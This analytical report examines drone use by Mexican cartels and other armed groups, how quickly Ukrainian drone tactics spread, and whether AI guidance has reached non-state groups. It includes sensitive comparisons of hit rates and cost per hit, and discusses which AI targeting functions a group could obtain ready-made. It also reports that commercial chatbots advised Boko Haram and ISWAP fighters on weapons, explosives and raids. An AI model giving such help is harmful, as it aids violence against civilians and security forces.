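Mexican traffickers were modifying commercial drones for smuggling by about 2010, according to Ginn and Goodwin's timeline. In 2015 smugglers flew 13 kg of heroin across the US border, and in 2019 a border agent in El Paso saw a drone being used as a lookout for an illegal crossing. The cartels began arming their drones in 2017, according to the same timeline, a year after the Islamic State did.

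At first the armed drones blew up on contact, so each made only one attack. By October 2021 Robert Bunker, a security researcher who studies the cartels, had noticed a move to drones that dropped their bombs and came back. He had seen the same shift in the Islamic State, and thought the change helped CJNG conserve its fleet. Reusing drones also lets a cartel keep practising with them, which may matter as much as the money saved.

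FPVs reversed this again, because they are usually lost in the attack. In return, they are fast and accurate enough to hit a moving truck or fly through a window. Stefano Ritondale, whose firm Artorias tracks cartel violence, told Altman that his sources blamed the failed attack of March 2025 on CJNG, which was fighting a faction of the Sinaloa Cartel in Nayarit. More videos of cartel FPVs appeared that July.

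CJNG then experimented with fibre-optic control, and Diálogo Américas' *Drug Cartel Drones* mentions social media images of Sinaloa Cartel members using it too. Some of the region's drone skills have local rather than Ukrainian origins. War on the Rocks points to Colombian traffickers' underwater drones, which grew out of a long tradition of smuggling by sea.

### How many attacks there have been

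The most careful count is *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels, 2021-2025*, by Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues (2026) at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. Using public information, including the conflict database ACLED, they found 221 armed drone incidents in Mexico that involved cartels or other criminal groups. Twenty-seven of the incidents, about one in eight, were fatal, and they killed 77 people in total. Small Wars Journal summarises the results under nearly the same title (2026).

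CJNG accounts for 42 of the incidents and La Nueva Familia Michoacana, a smaller cartel, for 28. In 136 cases nobody could identify the group. CJNG's share is 19% of all incidents but about half of those attributed to a known group, and its true share could lie well outside that range if other groups publicize their attacks less.

The yearly figures are also very uneven. La Nueva Familia Michoacana went from 6 incidents in 2023 to 20 in 2024 and then 2 in 2025. Fifteen of the 2024 incidents occurred within three days in March, when the group reportedly used more than 20 explosive devices. Those three days account for more than half of its five-year total, so a rise or fall between two years is weak evidence of how skilled the group had become.

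Other counts differ widely from NCITE's 221. A separate study by Haugstvedt, described in Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drones as Tools of Coercion* (2026), uses only 44 well-documented incidents from 2017 to 2024. A forum post on *The drone war in Mexico* repeats figures that it credits to the Defence Ministry, with 5 drone bombings in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. The total is about 600 in two and a half years, nearly three times what NCITE found in five. A forum post is a poor source, but a higher total is plausible because soldiers in remote districts see attacks that no journalist reports, so NCITE's figure is best read as a minimum.

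### What the drones are for

Cartels still use drones far more for surveillance than for anything else. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, says in *Use of UAS by FTO Designated Mexico Based Cartels* that several cartels were making hundreds of drone flights a day in early 2025, mostly to observe border authorities and help smugglers get past them. Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones now and in the future* puts the number of drones crossing into the United States at about 1,000 a month. Both figures can be right, because a drone with a good camera can watch a patrol without leaving Mexico.

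The NCITE researchers found that cartels use armed drones most often against civilians, community defence forces and rival groups. Attacks on police and soldiers are less frequent but seem to be increasing. In October 2025 CJNG attacked a prosecutors' compound with drones.

The attacks on civilians have the most bearing on who controls a place. El Faro's *Mexican Cartels Export Ukraine's Drone Warfare to Guatemala* cites Dulce Torres, a researcher at El Colegio de México, who says drones are driving rural communities from their homes. In 2026, some weeks after the death of CJNG's leader, Nemesio Oseguera, people in four settlements on the Michoacán coast reported explosive attacks on eight consecutive days and said no authority had intervened, according to Latin Times. A bomb from a quadcopter usually kills nobody, but nightly attacks may still make a family leave, without the cartel having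 to send gunmen into the village.

Haugstvedt interprets the attacks as coercion by a miniature air force. That seems a better description of most of them than terrorism or insurgency, because the cartel wants something specific, such as an empty village or a rival's retreat, and stops when it gets it. Coercion can also work with fairly unskilled pilots, because a village is a large target that doesn't move.

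### Fibre-optic drones in Sinaloa

In October 2026 the Mexican army twice seized fibre-optic equipment near El Rosario, in southern Sinaloa. Tribuna's *La Defensa Nacional alerta por el uso de drones adaptados por cárteles* (2026) lists 15 drones and 15 rolls of fibre seized on 4 October, and 48 drones and 44 rolls on 11 October, along with batteries, ammunition and body armour.

The defence secretary, Ricardo Trevilla, played down the find. He said that the drones were parts for assembly, were not very sophisticated and included nothing that could release explosives. That last point is only slightly reassuring, because these were FPVs, which don't usually drop anything. He confirmed that they were fibre-optic models that criminal groups had planned to assemble, but could not say which of the two Sinaloa Cartel factions operating in the area owned them. He also said that drone attacks by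 criminal groups had fallen considerably because of operations with the United States and anti-drone equipment the government had bought since 2025.

The seizure of more than 60 drones suggests that whoever acquired them planned more than an experiment. They evidently expected to face jamming and to have pilots or train some, though the seizure doesn't show that anyone could fly the drones. If Trevilla is right about the new equipment, they had good reason to expect jamming, and the government's purchases may themselves have given the cartels a reason to buy fibre-optic drones.

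### Did cartel members train in Ukraine?

The suspicion that the pilots trained in Ukraine dates to July 2025, when Intelligence Online, a French news outlet, reported that Mexico's intelligence service had warned Ukraine about volunteers joining its International Legion, the force for foreign fighters, to learn to fly FPVs. Ukraine was reportedly investigating several Spanish speakers, and the outlet quoted a Ukrainian security official as saying that some came to learn and then sell the knowledge elsewhere. Altman could not verify the report. In January 2026 Small Wars Journal described Mexicans and Colombians who had sought drone roles and completed structured training. It said some had forged papers and some had been in Mexican special forces or in the FARC, Colombia's largest guerrilla army until its 2016 peace deal.

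In the autumn of 2026, Al Jazeera released a 25-second video. *Fiber-optic drones and cartel members at the front* (Rodríguez, 2026) describes at least ten Latin American fighters in a forest, apparently on the Ukrainian side. One says he belongs to CJNG and that the man filming was in Los Chapitos, a faction of the Sinaloa Cartel. *México investiga supuesta presencia de integrantes de cárteles en Ucrania* (Dávila, 2026) reports that President Claudia Sheinbaum confirmed on 8 October that her security cabinet was examining the video and trying to find out whether the men were Mexican and how they had got there. She did not confirm that the video was authentic.

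On 20 October Russia accused Ukraine of training 80 cartel members in combat drones (Sustaita, 2026, *Rusia acusa a Ucrania de entrenar a cárteles mexicanos*). Russia has a strong motive to make this claim, especially to an audience in Washington, so it deserves little weight without independent evidence. In early December Ukraine's embassy publicly backed a Mexican inquiry into trafficking networks that recruit Mexicans for the war. *Ucrania respalda a Sheinbaum por investigación de mexicanos reclutados por Rusia* (Salazar, 2026) says these recruits were for the Russian side. Some of the Mexicans at the front may therefore be victims of fraud, and others may be there for the pay.

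Mexican officials have confirmed the seizures and the investigations, but not that any cartel member trained in Ukraine, came home and used the training. No public evidence connects the drones from El Rosario with anyone who did. A few such men probably exist, since many foreigners have fought in Ukraine and many reports suggest it. One competent instructor can train dozens of pilots, so this channel could matter even if few fighters have returned.

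### Colombia

Drone attacks took off faster in Colombia than in Mexico. The Defence Ministry counted 115 in 2024, when armed groups there first used drones in large numbers. That is about half of what NCITE found in Mexico over five years, although an official tally catches more than a search of public reports. In August 2025 a drone attack in Colombia brought down a police helicopter on a coca-eradication mission and killed at least 12 officers. Most accounts blame the Colombian attacks mainly on dissident FARC factions that are still fighting despite the peace deal. Miami Herald's *Report warns Latin America's criminals are turning drones into tools of war* says attacks across the region became more frequent, deadlier and more sophisticated in little over a year. CSIS's *Illicit Innovation* rates Latin America's drone threats as comparatively unsophisticated, but warns that they may be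 even harder to defend against because organised crime there is so widespread and dispersed.

Colombia's armed groups have ranks, camps and decades of experience making explosives, so adding a drone unit is a small change for them. The country also has many former soldiers, and a large number of them have gone to fight for Ukraine. Horowitz's theory predicts that these groups would start using drones quickly, but so does the returning-fighter explanation, and the attack counts can't distinguish between the two.

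### How long the lag is

A diffusion lag is the time between a method's first battlefield use and its first documented use by an armed group in another conflict. The table gives rough lags for three methods, with Mexico as the second conflict.

| Method | First battlefield use | Source | First documented in Mexico | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped munitions | Islamic State, by January 2017 | Rassler | By October 2021 | The Watch | Under 5 years |
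| FPV attack | Ukraine, widespread from 2023 | Altman | About March 2025 | Altman | About 2 years |
| Fibre-optic control | Ukraine, 2024 | Soldiers' reports from the front | By October 2025, possession only | Ginn and Goodwin | 1 to 2 years |

The lags seem to shrink quickly, but the first row counts only drones that drop bombs. If any armed drone counts, Ginn and Goodwin's dates of 2016 for the Islamic State and 2017 for the cartels give a lag of about a year, and the trend disappears. The last row uses too loose a measure, because owning a fibre-optic drone isn't the same as attacking with one.

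Every date in the table is a first documented use, which comes later than the first use. The delay is probably small in Ukraine, where thousands of cameras record the front, and larger in rural Mexico, where reporters risk their lives. A successful FPV also destroys most of the evidence. The March 2025 drone became known because it failed, and earlier ones may have worked. So the true lags are probably shorter than those in the table. Mexico also wasn't always the first place a method reached. The Syrian rebels who took Aleppo in late 2024 had FPVs some months before the first known ones in Mexico.

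Taken at face value, the table fits poorly with adoption-capacity theory, since the most demanding methods spread fastest. The most likely explanation is that groups build up organisational capital. A cartel that has bombed with quadcopters for five years already has a workshop, buyers and people who like flying, and the fibre-optic version is a modest step for an experienced FPV pilot. If so, lags would be short for groups that already fly drones and much longer for groups starting from nothing, so the Mexican figures shouldn't be applied to a militia that has never owned a drone.

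## What on-board AI adds to a cheap drone

On-board AI can replace some of the skill for which cartels and rebels otherwise have to hire pilots, train their own or send people abroad to learn. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who flew FPV drones for Ukraine, says the standard pilots' course takes about five weeks and doubts that its graduates are much good. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Washington think tank CSIS, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers for a 2025 study. She reports that soldiers learn to use the automatic functions of an AI-equipped drone in half an hour to a day.

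On-board AI does four fairly separate jobs. Some of them replace the pilot's skill, and others can replace the human decision to strike.

### Holding a target and finding the way

The simplest job is terminal guidance. Once the pilot has marked a target on the video, the software finds it in each new frame and steers the drone toward it. In a demonstration for Bondar, the pilot flipped one switch, a red square appeared around a moving truck, and the software took over the flying.

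Tracking software takes over steering from the pilot, but a person has still chosen the target. It helps most against moving targets. Bondar reports that the signal between pilot and drone can lag by two to three seconds, and in that time a truck driving at 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres. Software on the drone avoids this lag. It fails when the target goes behind trees or smoke or blends into the background, because it follows only a patch of the picture.

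Camera navigation replaces satellite positioning, which jamming also disrupts, and part of a human navigator's work. The software compares pictures of the ground with satellite images stored before take-off and estimates the drone's position. A simpler version measures how the ground moves past the camera and adds up the distance, so its errors grow as the drone flies. Both versions need landmarks, which are scarce over open water and fresh snow, and stored images go out of date when the season changes or shelling flattens a village. Height causes problems too. One American manufacturer told Bondar that its software at first worked only below 30 metres and later worked up to 300.

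People still do most of the work on a long flight. Planners use intelligence collected by Ukraine or its allies to plot routes for Ukraine's long-range drones, often with more than 1,000 waypoints. One operator described a 15-to-20-page mission plan that laid out the flight minute by minute. When Bondar was writing, the operators of the drone reportedly behind most successful strikes on Russian refineries still flew the final approach mainly by hand.

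### Recognising objects and coordinating drones

Recognition software draws boxes around objects in the camera picture and gives each a label such as "tank", "truck" or "person". Bondar puts its average combat range at about 1 km, up from 300 metres, and its range in the best conditions at 2 km. A Ukrainian operator quoted in Martyshchenko's *Found it, struck it* was delighted that the software could pick out a target a kilometre away that the pilot might not see. The software fails on disguised objects and on objects unlike those in its training images.

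If the labels appear on a pilot's screen, the software does the searching and the pilot decides whether to attack. If they go straight to the steering software, nobody decides whether to attack that particular target, and the drone fits the UN expert group's draft definition of an autonomous weapon, though from the outside it could look identical to the piloted one.

The hardest job is coordinating several drones. The software uses each drone's position and what its camera has found to divide the work, so that five drones don't all dive on the same truck. It replaces several pilots and the officer who would have assigned their targets. The drones usually have to exchange messages, so jamming can still disrupt the coordination, and one drone's mistake can spread to the others. As of early 2025, Ukrainian forces had tried this only in small experiments. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack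 Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026), an analysis in Small Wars Journal, still describes swarming as a feature that adds cost and that only a few drones offer.

The Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in September 2026, in *Without GPS and constant communication*, that AI helps drones navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but does not yet fully replace the operator. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to Kakissis (2026) in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*.

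### Where the 70 to 80% comes from

The best-known figures for what on-board AI achieves come from Bondar's study. She wrote that letting the software fly the final approach raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Her evidence is that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on these numbers. She describes no trial and gives no flight count, and some of the people she interviewed make the software. She also wrote that the number of drones needed per target falls from eight or nine to one or two, but this restates the same claim, since a drone that succeeds one time in eight takes eight attempts on average.

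In this study, a hit means the drone arrived within what operators call a "reasonable" radius of its target. The blast will probably hit a tank or a trench, but not necessarily at a weak point.

The gain from AI guidance depends on the pilot's skill. Elsewhere in the study Bondar reports that small, cheap FPVs usually succeed in 10 to 15% of missions, while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, takes the higher range as his baseline and says AI raises accuracy to around 80%. So guidance makes an ordinary pilot perhaps five times as effective and a very good one about twice as effective, as one would expect of software that replaces skill.

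The most useful independent check is a tally that Jajcay (2025) kept during six months at the front in 2024 and 2025 and reported in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*. His team flew without AI. In 43% of flights, the drone struck the right target and exploded. The rate was 20 to 30% after including the missions that the team had to refuse because of weather, faults or jamming.

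He also recorded why flights failed. Enemy jamming brought down 31%, his own side's jamming about 3%, and interference from other drones at least 3%. In about 10% the drone hit the target and the warhead didn't go off. Misses, crashes and flat batteries account for the remaining 10% or so.

These numbers allow a rough test of Bondar's. Suppose terminal guidance had saved every flight that jamming or interference ended, which is 37% of the total. About four in five of the drones that reached a target exploded (43 out of 53), so saving those flights would have raised the hit rate by about 30 percentage points, to 73%. That falls inside Bondar's range, so her figure isn't absurd. But the assumption is very generous, because jamming often cuts the link before the pilot has a target to mark. Even perfect flying would not have raised the hit rate of Jajcay's team above about 81%, because the software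 can't fix a faulty warhead.

National totals suggest a lower average. Ukraine recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025, according to DroneXL (2026), and defence officials cited in Osborne's *Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes* gave a matching figure of more than 800,000 targets. The Australian Army Research Centre estimates that Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month that year, or about 2.4 million in total, which is about three drones for every strike. The true strike rate for FPVs is probably lower, because the count includes reusable bombers that can each make dozens of strikes before being lost, although counting unfilmed strikes would raise it.

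In early 2025 Bondar estimated that the Ukrainian military wanted at least half of that year's drones to have AI guidance. If half had hit 75% of the time and the rest 15%, the average hit rate would have been 45%. So either far fewer than half had guidance, or the guidance worked less well than her interviewees believed. The Small Wars Journal analysis from May 2026 still puts typical FPV effectiveness at 20 to 50%, based on fragmentary Ukrainian data.

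Breaking Defense expected a million guided drones to bring "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", a figure that is hard to reproduce. If half of a fleet hits three or four times as often, the fleet scores 2 to 2.5 times as many hits. Any further increase would have to come from building more drones.

### What changed in 2026

By mid-2026 AI guidance was common. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that Ukrainian FPVs received it on a large scale from 2025 and mid-range drones from 2026. He thinks it has largely solved the jamming problem that frustrated Jajcay. The Singapore research institute RSIS (2026) agrees that Russian jamming had not kept pace. It describes drones that cost thousands of dollars, have a range of 30 to 200 km and steer themselves semi-autonomously to their targets. Analysts attributed 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles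 in May to such drones.

That is good evidence that guided drones work at a distance where an ordinary radio link would struggle. The hit rate is unknown, because nobody has published how many drones Ukraine launched to get those 130 strikes. Other things also changed in the same months. Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* gives much of the credit to the Starlink satellite network, which is almost impossible to jam and which Russian forces could no longer use. Russia was also short of drone pilots. No public data separate the effect of the software from that of the better link.

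Defences also matter far more for some targets than for others, and better guidance can't help a drone that has been shot down. A supply truck on a long, lightly guarded road is close to an ideal target for a guided drone. In long-range attacks on Russia, by contrast, only about one drone in ten reached its target, according to a RUSI study summarised in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*.

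### Cost per hit

Cost per hit is the price of a drone divided by the probability that it hits. A $500 drone that hits 15% of the time costs about $3,300 per hit. If guidance adds $200 to the price and raises the hit rate to 75%, the cost per hit falls to about $930. The table shows how much the cost per hit depends on the assumptions. The guided prices and the hit rates for guided and cable drones are illustrative. The last row adds the 2026 price of a 50 km cable to the price of a cheap radio drone, and both prices are from the Kyiv Independent.

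| Case | Drone | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance, ordinary pilot | $500 | 15% | $3,300 |
| No guidance, Jajcay's team | $500 | 43% | $1,160 |
| Guidance as Bondar's interviewees describe it | $700 | 75% | $930 |
| Guidance that works less well | $700 | 50% | $1,400 |
| 50 km fibre-optic cable | $2,850 | 75% | $3,800 |

A drone that costs 40% more pays for itself only if it hits at least 1.4 times as often. For an ordinary pilot, that means raising the hit rate from 15% to 21%, which is very plausible. Jajcay's team would have had to go from 43% to 60%. For a pilot who already hits more than 71% of the time, the extra $200 could never pay for itself. The savings therefore go mostly to forces with poor pilots. One manufacturer told Bondar that its add-on cost only $50 to $100, which would lower the threshold.

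Raising the hit rate from 15% to 75% cuts the number of drones a crew has to launch per hit from six or seven to one or two. The money saved is probably the smaller part of the gain, because every launch also takes a pilot's time and gives the enemy another chance to find the crew.

A hit also doesn't always destroy the vehicle. The Small Wars Journal analysis multiplies the probabilities of each stage of an attack, from launch to the warhead's effect. With its illustrative values, an FPV hits an undefended armoured vehicle 72% of the time but disables it only 50% of the time. Against a well-defended one, the chance of disabling it falls to 19%. The analysis also cites Ukrainian special forces data showing that stopping a heavily protected vehicle took 10 to 15 FPVs on average. At $500 each, that is $5,000 to $7,500, which is still very little to spend on stopping an armoured vehicle. Jajcay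 complained instead that most of his team's flights went to targets that a mortar or another drone had already struck. A mortar shell costs less than $100.

### Where the software fails

Ordinary cameras need light. In a Ukrainian winter it is dark for 14 hours a day, and Jajcay found that FPVs with night vision were scarce and cost twice as much as ordinary ones. Wind, rain, snow and fog kept his team's drones on the ground, and tracking software doesn't make a small quadcopter any better at flying through them. According to *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), bad weather is among the conditions Russian assault groups have learned to wait for. The weather limit seems to be loosening, though with more expensive drones. *Ukraine's pricey mid-range drones hit Russian vehicles up close again* (Axe, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Ukrainian forces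 used larger, costlier mid-range drones against Russian vehicles near the front in fog.

Both armies also set out decoys such as inflatable tanks and false artillery positions. Bondar lists these among the main obstacles to automatic recognition, but she also says AI can pick out decoys that fool people. A model can learn to recognize known decoys but may miss new kinds, so Ukrainian developers continually retrain their models.

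Retraining takes pictures, and many exist. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* that a data company plans to train recognition models on 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine. Ukrainian firms use much less because they train small models for narrow jobs. The footage from Ukraine mostly shows two armies' equipment in fields and towns, so a model trained on it would probably do worse on a mountain track in Yemen or under the forest canopy in Myanmar. Anyone who wanted to use it there would need local pictures to find out how much worse.

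Mistaken identity is a harder problem than poor light or scenery, because more training images don't fully solve it. Recognition software sorts objects into classes such as "truck", but mostly has no class for "enemy truck". In Ukraine the front line helps identify targets, since a vehicle moving close behind the Russian positions is quite likely to be military. In a civil war where soldiers, rebels and traders all drive the same pickups, there may be no such line, and a drone that chose its own targets would hit traders.

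Keeping a person in control of a drone protects civilians only if that person wants to spare them. An FPV pilot can see what the drone is about to hit, but the Institute for the Study of War notes that Russian FPVs hit plainly civilian targets so often that the practice has become known as a "human safari". A UN inquiry concluded that these tactics in southern Ukraine amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity.

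Terminal guidance also works only at short range. If a hill or a strong jammer cuts the link before the target comes into view, the pilot loses the drone, as they would without the guidance.

### Software or cable

On-board software and fibre-optic cable are alternative ways to overcome jamming. A cable works against jamming for the whole flight, including the kilometres before the target comes into view. It carries a clear picture to the end, so the pilot can still abort, and it needs no training images. A drone on a cable can also land beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle to pass.

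However, the cable snags on obstacles, and a drone that circles or doubles back may tangle it. Pilots therefore consider these drones even harder to fly than radio-controlled ones, and several whom Jajcay knew resisted using them. Cable prevents jamming but makes the shortage of good pilots slightly worse, while terminal guidance eases both problems for part of the flight. A force with experienced pilots might reasonably choose cable, but one that relies on beginners would gain more from the software.

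The Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50 km spool of cable rose from around $300 to around $2,500, which reduced Russia's ability to use cable-guided drones in large numbers, and that both sides import most of their cable from China. It describes Ukraine as far less reliant on cable than Russia, whereas Vivdych reported a 70% cable share for Ukraine's National Guard in September 2026. They may both be right, since the National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces and the Kyiv Independent was writing in the spring. Soldiers who could have had AI guidance were still choosing cable in large numbers a year after guidance became common, which they would hardly do if the software hit 80% of the time in all conditions.

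### What a group could get ready-made

Target-holding is the easiest of the four to obtain. Consumer drones have been able to follow a moving athlete since the mid-2010s, and Ukrainian developers built much of their work on free, published image software. The AI commonly comes in a separate module that attaches to an ordinary FPV, according to CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, the record of a public discussion. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software, and at least one locks its targeting function with a code, so a captured drone isn't much use, but others can still develop the same capability. Ukrainian forces showed drones with machine vision in March 2024, and Russian developers announced serial production of their own in May 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025).

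An unskilled group would still need a competent technician to make the software work with its drones. One Ukrainian company told Bondar that its own engineers took several weeks to a month to adapt its product to a new type of drone. The software therefore shifts the shortage from many pilots to a few technicians.

Software that recognises broad classes such as people and vehicles is nearly as easy to obtain, since ordinary commercial products include it. Recognising them reliably enough to let a drone choose its own victims takes local images, repeated retraining and tests of how often the software is wrong. A group that wants to hit only soldiers therefore faces an engineering problem that a group content to terrorise a town can ignore.

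Many commercial drones can use a camera to hold their position over the ground without satellites. Flying hundreds of kilometres by comparing the ground with stored images is harder. It takes recent images of the whole route, knowledge of the air defences along it and a series of test flights, all of which a state can provide more easily than a rebel workshop. An armed group would probably need a government sponsor for this, as the Houthis did for their long-range drones. Such a group also seems unable to buy a ready-made system that reliably coordinates many drones. Even Ukraine, with factories, engineers and a daily war in which to test such systems, had run only small trials by early 2025.

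Ukraine's biggest advantage may be feedback. Its forces film and log strikes by the hundred thousand, so developers can find out within weeks whether a new version works. An armed group that launches a few dozen drones a month would have trouble telling a software improvement from luck. Distinguishing a 50% hit rate from a 70% one with reasonable confidence takes roughly 100 flights with each version, and most such groups would rather use those 200 drones in attacks than in tests.

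## What is documented about AI-guided drones in armed groups' hands

The armies fighting in Ukraine use AI-guided drones on a large scale, and an armed group could get some of the same functions ready-made. It is much harder to find out whether any group has done so. Many articles say that terrorists or cartels have "AI drones", but writers use the phrase for an ordinary camera quadcopter that can follow a moving person, for an attack planned with a chatbot, or for a drone that software steered into its target. Only steering software would help a group's drones hit their targets despite jamming, so claims about it matter most here.

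### Four grades of evidence

Public claims about these drones fall into four grades, from strongest to weakest:

1. Named investigators examined wreckage or seized equipment and published what they found.
2. An official gave details that others could check, such as a date, a place and a description of the equipment.
3. An official made the claim without such details.
4. An analyst or journalist made the claim in a commentary without pointing to anything better.

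The grades measure how easily someone else could check a claim. A commentator may be right, and a ministry may give precise details that are false. Interviews with former fighters don't fit the list neatly, because they are first-hand but rely on memories that nobody else can inspect. It seems fair to give them about as much weight as a detailed official statement.

### The Islamic State's West African branch

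The Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) fights around Lake Chad, mostly in north-east Nigeria. In her April 2026 brief for the Egmont Institute, Goxho cited a UN report from February for the claims that ISWAP was importing spare parts and assembling drones locally, and that offline AI tools, which work without an internet connection, were accelerating this by helping the drones evade detection and jamming. If the UN had found that ISWAP was using AI in this way, it would be the most authoritative claim of its kind about any armed group.

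The United Nations' *Twenty-second report of the Secretary-General on the threat posed by ISIL (Da’esh)* (2026) says in paragraph 13 that ISWAP is adding to its drones by importing parts commercially and reassembling them. Paragraph 14 says the Islamic State and its affiliates were using AI more skilfully, but "primarily for propaganda purposes". The Secretary-General did not consider this a step change in what they could do. His threat assessment does not connect the AI with the drones.

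The claim might instead have come from the UN's Monitoring Team, the experts who follow the sanctions on the Islamic State and al-Qaeda. The United Nations' *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026) appeared the same week and has more detail. ISWAP carried out more than 500 attacks between January and October 2025, seven of them involving drones, compared with one drone attack in all of 2024. Governments also told the team that ISWAP was expecting 25 drones from parties in Sudan. On AI, the team too pointed mainly to propaganda. The exception was al-Shabaab, which was using AI along with encrypted messaging and satellite phones to avoid interception, a use unrelated to steering drones.

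The Secretary-General's next report, from the end of July, is firmer about AI. According to *Counter-Terrorism* (2026), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, investigators had found terrorists using AI to select targets, conduct counter-surveillance and evade the police. "Select targets" more likely refers to people choosing what to attack than to a weapon doing so, since it is listed with counter-surveillance and evading the police.

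Goxho's links suggest a simpler origin for the claim. One leads to a summary of the February report by APA News (2026), an African news agency, which mentions the imported parts but not AI. Another leads to Al Jazeera's *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?*, published on 11 February, in which Rida Lyammouri, an analyst at a Moroccan think tank, says that offline AI tools are accelerating the shift to drones and can help drones avoid traditional detection and jamming. Goxho's wording is so close to Lyammouri's that the article is very probably the source. If so, an analyst's comment about armed groups across the Sahel became a UN finding about ISWAP, and "can help" became "help". The same article says Islamic State affiliates use drones much less than Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel.

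The only tool Al Jazeera names is Mistral, a language model comparable to ChatGPT. A language model can advise the person preparing a drone, but it isn't the kind of software that tracks a target on camera. "Offline AI" here seems to mean a chatbot that works without an internet connection.

Lyammouri's employer, the Policy Center for the New South, had already written about offline AI in a July 2025 paper on JNIM. By May 2026 the claim had grown stronger. ADF's *Drone Terror Rising* (2026), an article in a magazine that US Africa Command publishes, says that in recent attacks terrorist groups had used drones that could find and attack targets without an operator. It names no attack, date or recovered drone. It then quotes Lyammouri and his co-author Niccola Milnes, who wrote that "greater onboard autonomy" could emerge over time, which suggests they did not think it had happened yet.

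Milnes later published a more specific list of what groups in the region can now do, in *Ai-enabled purple teaming for counter-drone security in Sahel* (2026). It includes FPV attacks on armoured vehicles, fibre-optic drones, combined drone and ground assaults on airfields, and a "swarm" of 25 drones, but not self-guiding drones. The swarm does not show that groups have them, because 25 drones with 25 pilots would look much the same from the ground.

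### AI as an adviser

The UN's emphasis on propaganda may be out of date. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement from which ISWAP split. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that in 57 face-to-face interviews she found both main factions using AI for weapons support, planning, security and reviews of past attacks. They used the leading commercial chatbots, and some commanders had been trained to use them. According to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* (2026), fighters asked AI for advice on captured weapons, raids and the explosives their drones carried. One said ISWAP had learned from AI to send smaller, better-coordinated units after forces of 200 had suffered heavy losses.

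Accounts from 27 people who have left a movement can't show how common the practice is, and these people may credit AI with lessons that the losses alone would have taught. But the accounts are first-hand and fairly specific. AI has probably made some of ISWAP's drone attacks more effective by advising the people who prepare them, so Goxho's brief is closer to the truth than its citation suggests. These drones still need a pilot in flight, though, and jamming could cut the link to them.

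### Cartels with "AI-enabled" drones

The usual claim that cartels use AI-enabled drones has even less support. Tran writes in *Leveling the Battlefield* that criminal organisations such as drug cartels have "adopted AI-enabled drones". The paper is a commentary for the Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute in Hawaii. Its example is a $5,000 drone that can carry about 35 pounds (16 kg) of drugs or weapons across a border, but Tran does not describe the drone's software. Tran mentions AI again only to say that more autonomous drones "could" identify and target border agents.

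The best official evidence, the fibre-optic drones seized near El Rosario, points towards human pilots. Soldiers found 59 rolls of fibre with 63 drones, so the owners evidently meant to fly nearly all of them by cable. A drone flown by cable could still use targeting software, but a cartel with reliable software would have less need to buy so much fibre.

### The Houthis, Hezbollah and Myanmar's resistance

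The claims about the Houthis and Hezbollah mostly resemble the one in Gamba's *Above the Battlefield* (2025). After a sentence about AI-assisted modifications to drones, Gamba writes that groups like Hamas, Hezbollah, the Houthis and the Islamic State "now deploy such systems in combat". "Such systems" could mean AI-assisted drones or just drones, and Gamba cites no specific incident. The AI-equipped drone in the article's illustrations is Russian. The Houthi drones it mentions are captured camera quadcopters, and its Hezbollah example is a Soviet-era reconnaissance drone that the group turned into a cruise missile.

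Investigators have examined far more equipment from the Houthis than from any other armed group on this list. Their best-known finds were drone engines, fuel-cell cylinders and missile parts, none of which is an AI module for a drone. Long-range Houthi drones reach their targets without a pilot, which an observer could easily mistake for AI, but they only have to fly to a preset point.

Neither Gamba nor Tran mentions Myanmar's resistance, and there seem to be no prominent claims that it uses AI-guided drones. Groups that Western governments treat as terrorists attract far more articles of this kind, so the lack of claims may reflect what commentators worry about more than what the groups can do.

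| Group | Claim | Made by | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISWAP | Offline AI helps its drones evade jamming | Goxho | Commentary, wrongly credited to the UN |
| ISWAP and Boko Haram | Chatbots advise on weapons, drones and raids | Former members, via HSToday | Comparable to a detailed official statement |
| JNIM | Modifies drones with offline AI | Policy Center for the New South | Commentary |
| Al-Shabaab | Uses AI to avoid interception | United Nations Monitoring Team | Official, little detail |
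| African terrorist groups | Drones find and attack targets alone | ADF | At best official, no detail |
| Houthis, Hezbollah, Islamic State | Use AI-assisted drones | Gamba | Commentary |
| Mexican cartels | Have "AI-enabled" drones | Tran | Commentary |
| Myanmar's resistance | No prominent claim | | |

The claims about AI that advises people are more modest and better supported. None of the table's claims that a drone guided itself is based on examined equipment or a detailed official statement.

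### Why the lack of proof is weak evidence

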